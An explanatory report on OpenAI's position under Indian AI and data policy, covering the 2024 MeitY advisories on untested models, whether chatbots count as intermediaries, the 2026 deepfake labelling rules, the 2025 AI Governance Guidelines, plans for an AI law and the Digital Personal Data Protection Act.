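# OpenAI and India's AI policy: the MeitY advisories, the AI Governance Guidelines and data protection

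## The March 2024 advisory on untested AI models and what replaced it

Since 2023, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has dealt with repeated changes in the Indian government's approach to governing artificial intelligence. In March 2024 officials told large technology companies to get permission before releasing untested AI models, then withdrew the requirement two weeks later. In November 2025 the government published the AI Governance Guidelines, which are voluntary. Over the same period it put a data protection law into effect, tightened its rules on online content and began to consider whether AI developers should pay for the works they train on. These policies matter to OpenAI because India is one of its largest markets by users. Much of the company's contact with officials was private, so what it wanted has to be pieced together from its own statements, press reports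 based on unnamed sources and trade association filings, which are not equally good evidence.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, known as MeitY, leads on AI policy and sent the March 2024 letters.

### Acts, rules and advisories

Parliament has passed no general law on AI, and MeitY has mostly worked from the Information Technology Act 2000, which only Parliament can amend. Section 87 lets the central government make rules, such as the IT Rules of 2021, which also bind companies as long as they stay within the Act. An advisory is only a letter telling companies how the ministry interprets duties they already have. Advisories have no statutory force, as Sinha (2024) pointed out in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* within days of the first March letter.

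Most of these duties fall on intermediaries, the Act's term for services that receive, store or transmit electronic records on behalf of others, such as internet providers, search engines, web hosts and online marketplaces. Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post, provided it observes "due diligence" as defined in the IT Rules. Rule 3(1)(b), which matters most here, requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing many kinds of material, including obscenity, impersonation, misinformation and threats to public order. An intermediary that doesn't comply can lose this protection and be sued or prosecuted over its users' content.

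This gives an advisory some indirect force. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, a note for the law firm PSA, argued that ignoring an advisory would not itself be a breach, but a company that did so could still breach the rule behind it. The government took a similar position in an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, about a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes. It said that failure to observe the duties restated in that advisory would amount to non-compliance with the IT Rules.

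### OpenAI in India in early 2024

OpenAI had no office in India at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in Delhi in June 2023. Late that year, the technology site TechCrunch reported that Rishi Jaitly, a former head of Twitter in India, was a senior adviser helping the company talk to the government about AI policy. Neither OpenAI nor Jaitly had commented when DT Next's *OpenAI working with ex-Twitter India head to navigate AI landscape* relayed the story.

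On 12 February 2024, with a general election approaching, OpenAI held a private roundtable in Delhi for digital rights groups, lawyers, disinformation reporters and other technology firms. The Hindu's *OpenAI executives discuss election misinformation and safety with civil society in India* describes the meeting based on participants' accounts. OpenAI's officials said they had come to learn which issues were most pressing, including deepfakes and misinformation. Rakesh Maheshwari, a senior MeitY official until 2023, urged them to consult the government and the Election Commission more deeply. Tripathy writes that OpenAI's representatives met Election Commission officials that month to discuss preventing misuse of ChatGPT in the election. Neither account mentions permission to release models.

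### The letter of 1 March

By most accounts, the advisory was a reaction to an answer from Gemini, the chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Google. A journalist asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, and it answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterized as fascist", as quoted in *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said the answer violated the intermediary rules and the criminal law. Google adjusted the model and pointed out that it was experimental. The advisory followed soon afterwards. Its text does not mention Gemini and is framed as a continuation of the December letter on deepfakes, so the evidence for the link is the timing and the minister's public anger.

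MeitY addressed its advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), to "all intermediaries / platforms". The controversial clause concerned "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, a phrase that covered large language models, generative AI and ordinary algorithms. Companies could offer these to users on the "Indian Internet" only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and after labelling the output as possibly fallible. The ministry suggested a pop-up for users to acknowledge the warning.

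The other demands were also broad. Companies had to ensure that their AI tools did not let users share anything unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b) or otherwise break the Act, and that their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of elections. Their terms of service had to tell users that they could lose their accounts or be punished for dealing in unlawful material. Where a tool could produce text, sound or images usable as misinformation or a deepfake, MeitY wanted a label or permanent identifier that would trace the item to the tool, the user or the first creator. MeitY threatened prosecution for breaches of the Act or the rules. The advisory took effect immediately, and companies had 15 days to submit an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report".

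DeepLearning.AI's article lists OpenAI among the advisory's recipients. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) gives a more exact list of eight: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube "(for Gemini)", Twitter, Snap, ShareChat and "Microsoft/LinkedIn (for OpenAI)". According to this list, the ministry was considering OpenAI's models but wrote to Microsoft, the company's largest commercial partner.

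### The case for permission and the case against

Three days later, on 4 March, Chandrasekhar began to narrow the advisory. He wrote on X that it was aimed at "significant platforms" and that only large platforms, not startups, needed permission. He called permission, labelling and user consent an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar*. In another post that day he reminded companies that they already had duties under IT and criminal law. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister above him, told reporters that the advisory concerned social media and would not affect AI in health care or farming, according to The Wire's *Modi Govt Now Says AI Advisory Only Advisory, Not Regulatory Framework*.

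The insurance remark contains a reasonable argument. Nobody knew who was legally liable for what a chatbot wrote. If a court treated the output as the company's own speech, the company could face civil and criminal claims without legal immunity. During an election season, a false or inflammatory answer could reach millions of people. A large firm that had shown its model to the government beforehand and warned its users would be better placed to argue that it had taken care. Limiting the duty to large platforms would put the compliance costs on the companies best able to pay them.

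The government had no evident power to offer this insurance, and the letter cited no provision authorising a system of prior approval. Sinha asked which provision allowed MeitY to protect a company that had broken the law, and why startups should go without that protection if it was real. Hindustan Times also asked whether users harmed by an approved model could sue the government that had approved it. Tripathy considered the clause arguably an overreach because it amounted to licensing AI without any power in the Act to do so.

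Companies could not tell how to comply either. No law defined "under-testing" or "unreliable", and the word "platform" appears in neither the Act nor the IT Rules. Every large language model makes mistakes, so a strict reading of "unreliable" would have covered all of them, including ChatGPT. India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for showing that a model was reliable enough, and MeitY had not said what an application should contain or how it would decide.

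Founders objected most loudly. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai of KissanAI, which builds farming models, called it "terrible and demotivating", then welcomed the exemption for startups and asked the ministry to define "startup" by revenue and number of users. Others feared a "license-raj", a term for the permit system that governed Indian industry for decades after independence. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, noted that the Indian chatbot Krutrim, launched the month before the advisory, also fabricated many answers but drew much less attention than Gemini. It argued that a threshold based on size would leave such errors unaddressed while giving the state leverage over foreign firms.

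The exemption also existed only in a minister's social media post, which does not amend a ministry's letter, let alone a rule. The letter still read "all intermediaries".

### What changed on 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. The table below compares the two versions. Its description of the later one draws on Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* and on notes by two Indian law firms, AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

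| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed before offering under-testing or unreliable models | Dropped |
| Status report | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning about fallible output | Label needed; consent pop-up suggested | Kept; an equivalent to the pop-up will also do |
| Unlawful content | No breach of Rule 3(1)(b) or the Act | Kept, and extended to other laws in force |
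| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Kept |
| Terms of service | Must tell users the consequences of unlawful content | Kept |
| Synthetic media | Label or identifier that traces the tool, user or first creator | Kept, and extended to users who later alter the item |
| Start date | Immediate | Immediate |

The second letter was milder on the point that had caused the outcry but somewhat wider elsewhere. Its labelling clause also covered "further development on such models", as quoted in Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*, which seems to include products built on someone else's model. JSA and the privacy professionals' association IAPP both count the warning about criminal liability among the changes, but MeitY had already threatened prosecution on 1 March. The new text included neither minister's clarification.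 It still applied to all intermediaries and platforms, and it still did not define "unreliable".

It is not certain why MeitY retreated. AZB & Partners wrote that it was "presumably" because of industry concerns. Nachiappan, in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the retreat as a sign that the government was agile enough to correct itself quickly, and expected it to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring new models to India. He also wrote that foreign technology firms had taken "sharp umbrage" at the first letter, but did not name the firms.

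OpenAI's position is unknown. The coverage in Business Today, Inc42 and Hindustan Times contains no OpenAI statement on either letter, and the complaints from Perplexity and KissanAI don't establish OpenAI's view. The company had a commercial interest in releasing models without a permit, but that is not evidence that it lobbied. It also had no employees in India at the time. Phartiyal (2024), in *OpenAI makes first India hire*, reported on 19 April, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had hired Pragya Misra to lead public policy and partnerships. She had worked for Truecaller and, before that, for Meta, where she led WhatsApp's 2018 campaign against misinformation. She was to start at the end of April, about six weeks after the permission clause was removed. Jaitly or staff abroad could have spoken to officials in March, but no account shows that they did.

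### Whether ChatGPT is an intermediary

In both letters, MeitY assumed that the IT Rules apply to companies whose products generate content themselves. But the IT Act's definition of an intermediary was written for services that carry other people's messages, and it fits chatbots poorly.

In its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, a response to a later proposal, the digital rights group SFLC.in argued that the IT Rules do not apply to AI chatbots. Under section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act, an intermediary handles a record "on behalf of another person". The Act uses a separate word, "originator", for whoever sends or generates a message, and expressly excludes intermediaries from that category. SFLC.in reasoned that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude are not intermediaries because they generate text in response to a prompt rather than simply hosting or transmitting what the user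 supplied. On this view, MeitY cannot extend the rules to chatbots by amendment, because a rule cannot enlarge the Act on which it depends, so only Parliament could bring chatbots under the rules.

The argument is strong for the typical case, but the second part of the definition covers anyone who "provides any service with respect to that record". A user who pastes a document into ChatGPT and asks for a translation has arguably received such a service. Tripathy treated ChatGPT as an intermediary without discussion.

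The ministers' clarifications weakened the government's position. Vaishnaw had said that the advisory was meant for significant social media intermediaries, which the IT Rules define as services with at least five million registered users in India that mainly enable interaction between two or more users. Hindustan Times pointed out that a conversation with ChatGPT involves one user and a machine. Under Vaishnaw's interpretation, the advisory did not cover ChatGPT, even though the ministry had sent a copy to Microsoft "for OpenAI".

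If OpenAI were classed as an intermediary, it would owe due diligence under the IT Rules. Without that status it would avoid those duties, but it could not invoke section 79 when someone sued over an answer. Even as an intermediary, it might have the duties without the protection. Section 79 requires either that a service does not "select or modify the information" it transmits or that it provides access to a communication system, and a chatbot would struggle to meet either condition.

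The government has declined to settle whether chatbots are intermediaries. In July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, asked whether they are, and whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish systems that pass on third-party content from those that generate their own. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), Jitin Prasada, by then the junior minister, replied that both the definition and the exemption from liability depend on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs. In the same reply he described rules that require intermediaries to prevent users from "creating" and "generating" unlawful synthetic content, a duty that makes most sense for a company that supplies the generator.

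### From advice on labels to a binding rule

Those rules developed from the labelling demand, the part of the March letters that lasted. In October 2025 MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules on "synthetically generated information". Any intermediary whose tools could create or alter such material would have to mark it with a permanent label or identifier. The label would have to cover at least 10% of the visible surface of an image or video, or the first 10% of an audio recording's running time. Large social media services would also have to ask users whether an upload was synthetic and check their answers by technical means.

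The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), a trade body, called the draft "unimplementable". According to Aryan's *AI content norms unimplementable*, its filing focused on the definition, which depended on whether AI-made content appeared "reasonably authentic". The association argued that a colour-corrected photograph looks authentic but misleads nobody, and that satire may look false on purpose and do no harm. It also said that existing law already dealt with unlawful content however people made it, and that labelling technology was not yet reliable or able to work across services. SFLC.in similarly complained about breadth and doubted that any identifier could survive a file's move between platforms. Aryan's article names no individual company behind the IAMAI filing, so it is not clear evidence of OpenAI's view.

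MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, giving companies ten days to adapt. IAMAI got some of what it wanted. Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that the rules replaced the 10% measure with a requirement that labels be "prominent", and that the definition excluded routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses. The article, published in August, mistakes the February rules for new proposals. Singh describes the regulated material as audio, visual or audio-visual, whereas the March 2024 letters also covered text. If that is correct, the labelling duty affects OpenAI's image, voice and video tools far more than ChatGPT's written answers.

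In other respects the rules were stricter than the trade body wanted. They made labels compulsory, along with traceable metadata where feasible. The law firm Freshfields' summary, *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, also lists filtering technology among the new obligations. The government cut the time for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three. In 2024 companies could treat such measures as advice, but an intermediary that fails to comply with the new rules can lose its protection from liability under section 79.

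In a March 2026 draft, MeitY proposed making compliance with its advisories, clarifications and codes of practice part of due diligence, and so a condition of safe harbour. Until then, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, platforms could "contest or delay acting on advisories without consequence". Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) objected that companies would have to obey a range of executive instructions in place of a court order or government notification. A legal commentary on Mondaq cited the March 2024 letter as a warning, because advisories skip the procedural safeguards that apply to rules and have at times gone further than the Act allows.

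If such a rule had been in force on 1 March 2024, any intermediary that released an "unreliable" model without permission would have risked losing its legal protection from that day, and founders' complaints on X might have had less effect. In August 2026 an official said that MeitY might notify this provision separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Meanwhile, the ministry has continued to send letters, and in the latest, covered in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) on 2 December, it calls on platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect them.

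## The 2025 AI Governance Guidelines and OpenAI's lobbying

The government had already begun work on a general AI policy when MeitY sent its March 2024 letters. In 2023 it formed an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, and in November that year the group set up a subcommittee on AI governance. This work produced the AI Governance Guidelines two years later. They advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, nearly the reverse of what MeitY demanded in its first letter. OpenAI executives were in contact with the government while it was preparing the text. By late 2026 the government had changed course again and was planning a law.

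### How the committee wrote them

MeitY published the subcommittee's draft for public comment on 6 January 2025. It later extended the deadline from 27 January to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation* (2025). The draft contained eight principles and six recommendations. It proposed a body to coordinate policy between ministries, a technical secretariat to advise that body, a database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments by companies.

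In its *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the policy group RegHorizon objected to adopting standards that richer countries had written for themselves. It also worried that putting the secretariat under MeitY's supervision could lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the organisations it oversees, and that government or Big Tech projects might receive preferential treatment.

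It's unclear how many people responded. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told the Lok Sabha on 19 March that MeitY had received over 100 suggestions (Storyboard18, 2025). The final *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh et al., 2025) report more than 2,500 submissions. Prasada may have been counting organisations while the committee counted individual comments, but neither explained the figure.

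In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to review the comments and write the final version. Ravindran and two other members, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of the software think tank iSPIRT, had served on the subcommittee behind the draft, so they helped to judge criticism of their own work. Five of the 11 people listed were officials from MeitY, its IndiaAI programme or the telecoms department. The others included Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Amlan Mohanty, who had examined the case for new AI rules with a colleague at the think tank Carnegie India in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024). No one was listed as affiliated with OpenAI or a digital rights group.

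In its press release, MeitY (2025) described one member, Kalika Bali, as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. The guidelines give only Bali's government role, as an adviser to IndiaAI on safe and trusted AI. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest commercial partner and their interests overlap, but the two companies also compete, and Bali's membership doesn't show that either company shaped the text.

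The committee replaced the draft's eight principles with seven, which it adapted from an August 2025 report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The final list drops the draft's separate principle on privacy and security and adds one called "Innovation over Restraint". An expert committee and an AI Safety Institute took over the advisory work that the draft had given to the technical secretariat. The committee kept the coordinating body, the incident database and the voluntary commitments.

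MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible".

### What they ask of a developer

The other six principles are trust, putting people first, fairness and equity, accountability, systems that users and regulators can understand, and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most appear in some form in AI policies around the world. "Innovation over Restraint" is more distinctive because it means officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal.

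The practical advice in the AI Governance Guidelines covers anyone who develops or deploys AI in India, so it applies to OpenAI even though the company trains its models elsewhere. The guidelines say a developer should obey Indian law and be able to show that it does when a regulator asks. It should adopt voluntary codes on matters such as privacy, fairness and security, and give people a way to report harm and get an answer within a reasonable time. It should also publish reports on the risks its systems pose to people in India, though it may send sensitive parts to regulators in confidence. The guidelines also advise exploring technical safeguards, such as automated checks for bias and methods of making a model "unlearn" data.

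The guidelines set no penalty for a company that obeys the law but ignores their other recommendations. The committee hoped other pressures would persuade companies to follow them. Companies could publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses, and competitors and civil society could report broken promises. Parliamentary committees could question firms about their commitments. The government could reward cooperative companies with public certification or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products with some legal immunity.

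The text is less consistent about keeping measures voluntary than its summary suggests. Ravindran and colleagues recommended that the government "mandate" complaint mechanisms and "impose obligations" in proportion to a company's function and the risk of harm. They expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured and suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance within 9 to 12 months.

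The committee wanted a national database to which companies, regulators and individuals would report harm caused by AI. It would also draw on smaller databases run by sectoral regulators. Companies could report confidentially and without facing penalties, because the purpose was to learn what was going wrong. Officials would use the reports to classify risks specific to India. The weakness is that the evidence for future regulation would depend partly on companies volunteering their own failures.

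Three bodies would oversee the system. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and explain how existing laws apply to AI. It would have no enforcement powers. Those would stay with sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank.

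The guidelines therefore leave much of the substance to other laws. The committee wrote that the IT Act and the criminal code already cover deepfakes that impersonate people, and that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act governs training models on personal data without consent. It left copyright to a separate government committee, but favoured letting developers copy works for computer analysis while still protecting copyright holders.

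The guidelines largely accepted SFLC.in's concern about intermediaries. In their view, the immunity in section 79 of the IT Act would not apply to many systems that generate or modify content. They recommended amending the Act to settle how the law classifies AI companies and who is liable for what. Eight months later, the government had still not settled these questions.

### Voluntary commitments or binding duties

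Part of MeitY's argument in 2025 was that AI products change faster than parliament can legislate, so a detailed law might be built around chatbots just as companies moved on to agents that act on their own. Voluntary measures can change quickly, and experience with them can show which duties are worth making compulsory. Fraud, impersonation and many kinds of discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. A general licensing system would also be expensive for small Indian companies, while OpenAI and Google could afford the legal work. The failure of the March 2024 permission requirement supports this argument.

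Relying on existing regulators doesn't necessarily mean weak regulation. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from frontier AI, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The Reserve Bank also published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including those from other companies. Under this guidance, a bank using OpenAI's technology would have to account for it even without a general AI law.

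Digital rights groups, including the Internet Freedom Foundation, Access Now and IT for Change, have called for binding duties and legal protection for people's rights. A voluntary commitment binds only the companies that make it, and they can drop it when it becomes expensive. Someone wrongly refused a job or a loan by an AI system needs a right to an explanation and an authority that can order a remedy. A transparency report provides neither, and a company that handles complaints through its own page is judging its own conduct.

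In the guidelines, the committee acknowledged several points on which this case depends: voluntary frameworks lack legal force, current law is unclear about AI companies, and India's regulators have limited capacity. The government has spent little on fixing the last problem. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, as 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion). Computing capacity gets 44% of this, while safe and trusted AI, which includes the safety institute's work, gets 20.46 crore, or about 0.2%. With a share of that 0.2%, the institute would struggle to examine OpenAI's models in depth, whether the tests were voluntary or compulsory.

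The strongest reply to the critics is that enforcing a new law would require the same scarce experts. That is a reason to keep the first duties few and simple, such as compulsory incident reporting by the largest developers, but it doesn't justify making them optional.

MeitY did not follow the voluntary approach consistently. On deepfakes, the committee had recommended that the new governance group review the existing rules and propose further legal measures if necessary. MeitY notified its compulsory labelling rules in February 2026, two months before the group existed. The rules gave companies binding duties on AI, but under a law from 2000 and without a parliamentary debate on what those duties should be.

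### OpenAI's contacts with the government

OpenAI's public statements in India during this period were mostly about investment and cooperation. At the Global IndiaAI Summit in Delhi on 3 July 2024, Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI vice president, praised Bhashini, the government's language translation project, and expressed support for the IndiaAI Mission, according to IndiaAI (2024). The cabinet had approved the mission on 7 March that year, between MeitY's two letters on untested models. The mission pays for subsidised computing, public datasets, training and Indian-made models, so OpenAI could support it without committing to a position on regulation.

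Altman returned to Delhi on 5 February 2025 and met Vaishnaw. The minister wrote on X that they had discussed India's plan to develop its own chips, models and applications, and that Altman was willing to collaborate on all three. The next day OpenAI executives held two closed meetings with technology and policy groups. Inc42's *OpenAI Execs Meet Stakeholders To Discuss India's AI Ecosystem*, which relies on a Business Standard report, describes the executives as trying to understand India's policies on AI and data, and the difficulties its copyright law might cause as OpenAI expanded.

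These meetings took place three weeks before comments closed on the draft guidelines, so OpenAI could have discussed the draft at them. Inc42 reports that executives asked about policy, which doesn't establish that they pressed for changes. The guidelines list private companies and industry associations among the commenters but don't name them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI made a submission. Indian citizens can request ministry documents under the Right to Information Act 2005, although its exemptions include one for commercial confidence.

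OpenAI continued to cooperate with the government in June 2025, before the new committee began its work, when it and the IndiaAI Mission launched an Indian version of OpenAI Academy, the company's AI skills training programme. This gave OpenAI a working relationship with the ministry responsible for regulating it. It also supported the government's own aim of providing AI training, to which the guidelines devote a whole chapter.

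At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said the world "obviously" needed safeguards, "urgently, like we have for other powerful technologies", as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. He suggested an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) contrasts this with his warning the year before that too tight an approach could hold America back in the AI race.

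The two statements are compatible if Altman wants international oversight of the most powerful systems and light national rules for everything else. Indian officials can't tell from either statement whether he would support a domestic AI law, or what he thinks it should contain. OpenAI's more concrete announcement at the summit was an initiative to build AI infrastructure and skills for India, where ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026).

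### The turn towards a law in 2026

On 30 March, six weeks after the summit, parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI, as well as age restrictions on some platforms. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026) adds that the committee noted continuing work on a Digital India Act, which would create a new legal framework covering AI. Singh's *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* (2026) reports that the ministry had maintained that existing measures were enough, including the data protection rules and the new three-hour deadline for removing deepfakes. The committee lists five hearings with witnesses between January 2025 and January 2026, all with ministries and public agencies and none with OpenAI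 or any other AI company.

In April the government set up the coordinating body that the guidelines had proposed, but made it more political. Ravindran's committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair. Instead, Vaishnaw became chair, with Prasada as his deputy, according to PTI's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The government also renamed the body the AI Governance and Economic Group and gave it the job of planning for AI's effects on employment. The group will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending partly on whether the law and the labour market are ready for them. Two days later the government announced the expert committee, whose members come from universities, digital policy and the technology industry, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG*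 (2026).

On 11 June Vaishnaw broke with the guidelines' main conclusion, telling the Press Trust of India that India needed a new law specifically for AI because "the world of AI is very different" from the one in which parliament passed the IT Act. On 9 July Krishnan said that the government would consult different groups and begin drafting AI regulation. In an August column, Nadkarni called this the clearest sign yet of a dedicated law, but noted that its form, scope and relationship to existing legislation were undecided.

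Meanwhile, the ministry showed that it could still delay a product without an AI law. It asked WhatsApp to hold back a new username feature in India until the ministry had finished consulting on the risk of fraud, and gave the company three days to explain why it should not face action under section 79 and the IT Rules. Nadkarni reported concerns that the government was in effect using safe harbour as a "prelaunch product-approval mechanism". Founders had made a similar objection to the March 2024 letter, although the WhatsApp feature did not involve untested AI models.

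By September, incidents involving AI agents had renewed debate over binding oversight and independent testing of frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He called safety its most important subject and singled out deepfakes, as quoted in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks. His proposal therefore kept much of the 2025 approach. A law of this kind might require safeguards but let companies design and run most of them, which would be much easier for OpenAI to accept than a permit for each model.

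On 23 October, Vaishnaw repeated that AI's risks now justified a law and said the consultation would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper missed its deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The explanation came amid international concern about AI and encryption.

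## The data protection law and the storage of ChatGPT data in India

Parliament passed a general law on personal data in August 2023. Its main duties take effect in May 2027 and will govern what OpenAI does with the personal details that Indians type into ChatGPT. According to one press report, MeitY has pressed the company to decide whether to store those details in India. The law doesn't currently require companies to do so, although it lets the government require it of some.

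### What the Act requires

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (DPDP Act; Ministry of Law and Justice, 2023) puts most duties on the "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For a personal ChatGPT account, that is OpenAI. If a bank builds a customer service tool on OpenAI's models, the bank would normally be the fiduciary and OpenAI its "data processor", and the bank would be responsible for what OpenAI did with the data. The Act also applies to data processed abroad to offer services to people in India, so it covers ChatGPT even if OpenAI runs it from the United States.

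A company usually needs consent to use a person's data. The person must give it freely, for a specific purpose and through a clear affirmative action. Before asking, the company must send a notice describing the data and the purpose. Consent covers only the data necessary for that purpose, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. If people consented before the Act takes effect, the company can keep using their data until they withdraw consent, but it must send them a notice as soon as practicable.

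The Act allows some processing without consent, including when someone volunteers data for a stated purpose and doesn't object to its use. OpenAI could argue that this covers using people's data to answer their questions. It would be a weak basis for using the data for training, because most people don't ask ChatGPT questions for that purpose.

The Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone else is legally required to publish. Its example of the first kind is a blogger who posts her own details on social media. This exemption is useful to OpenAI because developers train language models partly on text from the public web. However, it doesn't cover a friend's post about a person's illness, and a developer collecting billions of pages can't easily separate such posts from exempt data. The Act also exempts research that follows certain standards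 and isn't used to make decisions about particular people. It doesn't define research, so it's unclear whether training a commercial model could qualify.

The government can designate some companies as "significant data fiduciaries", based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to elections or national security. These companies must appoint a data protection officer in India and hire an independent auditor. Under the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025), they must also assess their effect on people's rights every year and check that their algorithms are unlikely to put those rights at risk. Chambers and Partners' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* suggests that companies operating AI systems could be designated. OpenAI is an obvious candidate because it has so many Indian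 users.

The maximum penalty under the law is 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), for failing to take reasonable precautions against a data breach. The limit is 200 crore for breaking the rules on children and 50 crore for most other violations, such as ignoring a deletion request. The Data Protection Board, which will enforce the law, can fine a company only for violations the Board considers significant. The fines go to the government, not to the person harmed.

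### When the duties start

MeitY published draft rules in January 2025 and received 6,915 comments, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. That total doesn't show whether OpenAI sent one. The final rules came out in November 2025 and take effect in three stages:

- The provisions setting up the Board applied immediately.
- In November 2026 companies could begin applying to become "consent managers", which let people give, review and withdraw consent in one place. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported the government's announcement on 14 November.
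- The duties that matter most to OpenAI, including those on notice, consent, children, deletion and transfers abroad, start in May 2027.

Sources differ by a day on the last date. The notification is dated 13 November 2025, but the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas counts from publication on 14 November and gives 14 May 2027. *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026) gives 13 May.

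In January 2026 MeitY met companies including Meta, Google and Apple and suggested applying the rule on foreign transfers immediately, according to Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026). It also proposed giving significant data fiduciaries 12 months to comply instead of 18. It is unclear whether the government adopted either proposal. The general deadline seems not to have moved, since Sharma's article, from September, and Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* (2026), from November, still give May 2027 for the principal rules. The government could, however, have brought individual provisions forward.

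The government issued an order in 2026 to resolve difficulties in applying the Act. According to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), the order clarifies consent for children and people with disabilities and the duty to carry out audits. Companies will have to read the order together with the original provisions on those subjects.

On the published timetable, none of the DPDP Act's main duties binds OpenAI today. Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* lists the repeal of section 43A of the older IT Act among the last changes to take effect, so that section remains in force until May 2027. It makes companies pay compensation if their negligent security for sensitive personal data causes someone a loss. The government said in 2011 that the detailed rules under section 43A applied to companies located in India, so it is doubtful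 how far they apply to a service run from America.

Enforcement may also be slow to start. In August, *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) described the Board as "established in law, absent in fact", even though courts were already referring people to it. In late November, *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) was still asking whether the Board was ready for the consent managers' applications.

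### A 16-year-old in Pune

If a 16-year-old in Pune opened a personal ChatGPT account after May 2027, OpenAI would need a parent's "verifiable consent" before processing any of her personal data, including symptoms or medicines she typed in. The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI would have to check that the parent was an identifiable adult, so it could not rely on her ticking a box to say that her parents agreed. For the check, it could use identity details it already held, details the parent supplied or a digital token from an authorised body.

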